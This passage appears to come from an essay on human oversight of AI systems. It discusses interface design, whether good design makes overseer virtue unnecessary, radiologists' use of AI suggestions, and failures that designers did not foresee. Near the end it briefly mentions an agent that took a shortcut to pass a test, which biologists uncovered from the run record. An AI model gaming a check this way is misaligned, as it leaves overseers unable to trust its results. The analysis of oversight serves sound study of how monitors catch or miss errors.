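The workshops show what overseers want but not what works, because they didn't measure how many wrong marks people found. The two can differ, as they did for the what-if questions. Overseers' requests are better evidence of what motivates them, which matters because an overseer who finds the work pointless probably won't do it well for long.

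The design of the job limited how much the interface could help. Some participants felt so responsible for the marks that they would have finished the checking in their free time. Sorting the answers can help an overseer choose which to read in 20 minutes, but only a manager can give her an hour or tell her she doesn't have to check them all. Faas and colleagues therefore say that supervisors shouldn't assign unmanageable responsibilities, and suggest that an employer could combine dull oversight with other work.

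### Whether good design makes virtue unnecessary

Some of these results might suggest that employers should stop worrying about character. The argument would go like this:

1. Overseers need virtues such as diligence and courage only so that they notice errors and correct them.
2. Good design can get people without those virtues to notice and correct errors just as well.
3. So good design makes virtue unnecessary.

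The second step is true of some errors. If an agent has no permission to delete the customer database, it makes no difference how careless the engineer is, just as nobody needs to be careful about opening a microwave oven that switches off when its door opens. Employers should prevent errors this way wherever they can, because it works even when the overseer is tired.

An interface can't replace the overseer's judgement when somebody still has to recognise the error. In the meal task, people followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions even after a forcing step. A form can require a radiologist to write down her own reading, but she can write "no bleed" without looking at the scan.

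A well-designed interface shifts some of the need for virtue from the overseer to the people who design it. They have to choose the assumption questions even though users prefer the what-if questions, and defend an unpopular delay to a manager who wants faster reviews. As with Laux's institutions, this is an improvement if these people have more time and better information than the overseer. But the experiments didn't measure diligence or courage, so we can't tell from them how much better a virtuous person would have done with the same interface.

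### Whether the judgement is still her own

On Sosa's account, a competence is always an ability to succeed in the right circumstances. A radiologist who is good at spotting bleeds still has that competence if she needs glasses to do it. A good interface could be another such circumstance, so a radiologist who reads carefully only because her software makes her could still deserve credit for reading well.

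In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. They argued that his notebook is part of his memory. Their reasons include that he always has it with him and trusts it without question. An interface can't become part of an overseer's judgement in quite this way, because she must not trust a system without question.

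A better test is what she would do if the interface changed. Suppose two radiologists use software that prompts them for their own reading before showing the AI's, and then an update removes the prompt. One keeps writing her reading down on paper because she understands the purpose of doing so. The other stops, glad to save the time. Their records before the update may be identical, but only the first radiologist had made the habit her own. A responsibilist would add that she kept it because she cares about getting the diagnosis right.

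### Failures the designers did not foresee

Interfaces direct overseers' attention to the failures that designers expected, which can draw attention away from other failures. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one of the scans, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it, although it was 48 times the size of an average growth.

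Suppose an interface raises the share of expected kinds of error that an overseer catches from 60% to 90%, but lowers the share of unexpected kinds from 60% to 40%. If 18 of every 20 errors are of expected kinds, she catches 17 of the 20 instead of 12. The interface is worth having unless an unexpected error does more than 13.5 times the harm of an expected one. An unexpected error could do that much more harm, because nobody has prepared for it and it may continue for months.

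When designers haven't anticipated a failure, the overseer has to rely on her knowledge of the task and her willingness to pursue something odd. The biologists found the agent's shortcut because they asked how it had reached an answer that had already passed the test. They could investigate only because they had a record of the run and time to read it, so good design helped even though nobody had anticipated that mistake.

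Employers can make it possible for overseers to report new faults. A radiologist can't do this if she has to choose her reason for an override from a list of known faults, so the list needs a space for other reasons. Someone with the authority to switch the tool off also has to read what she writes.
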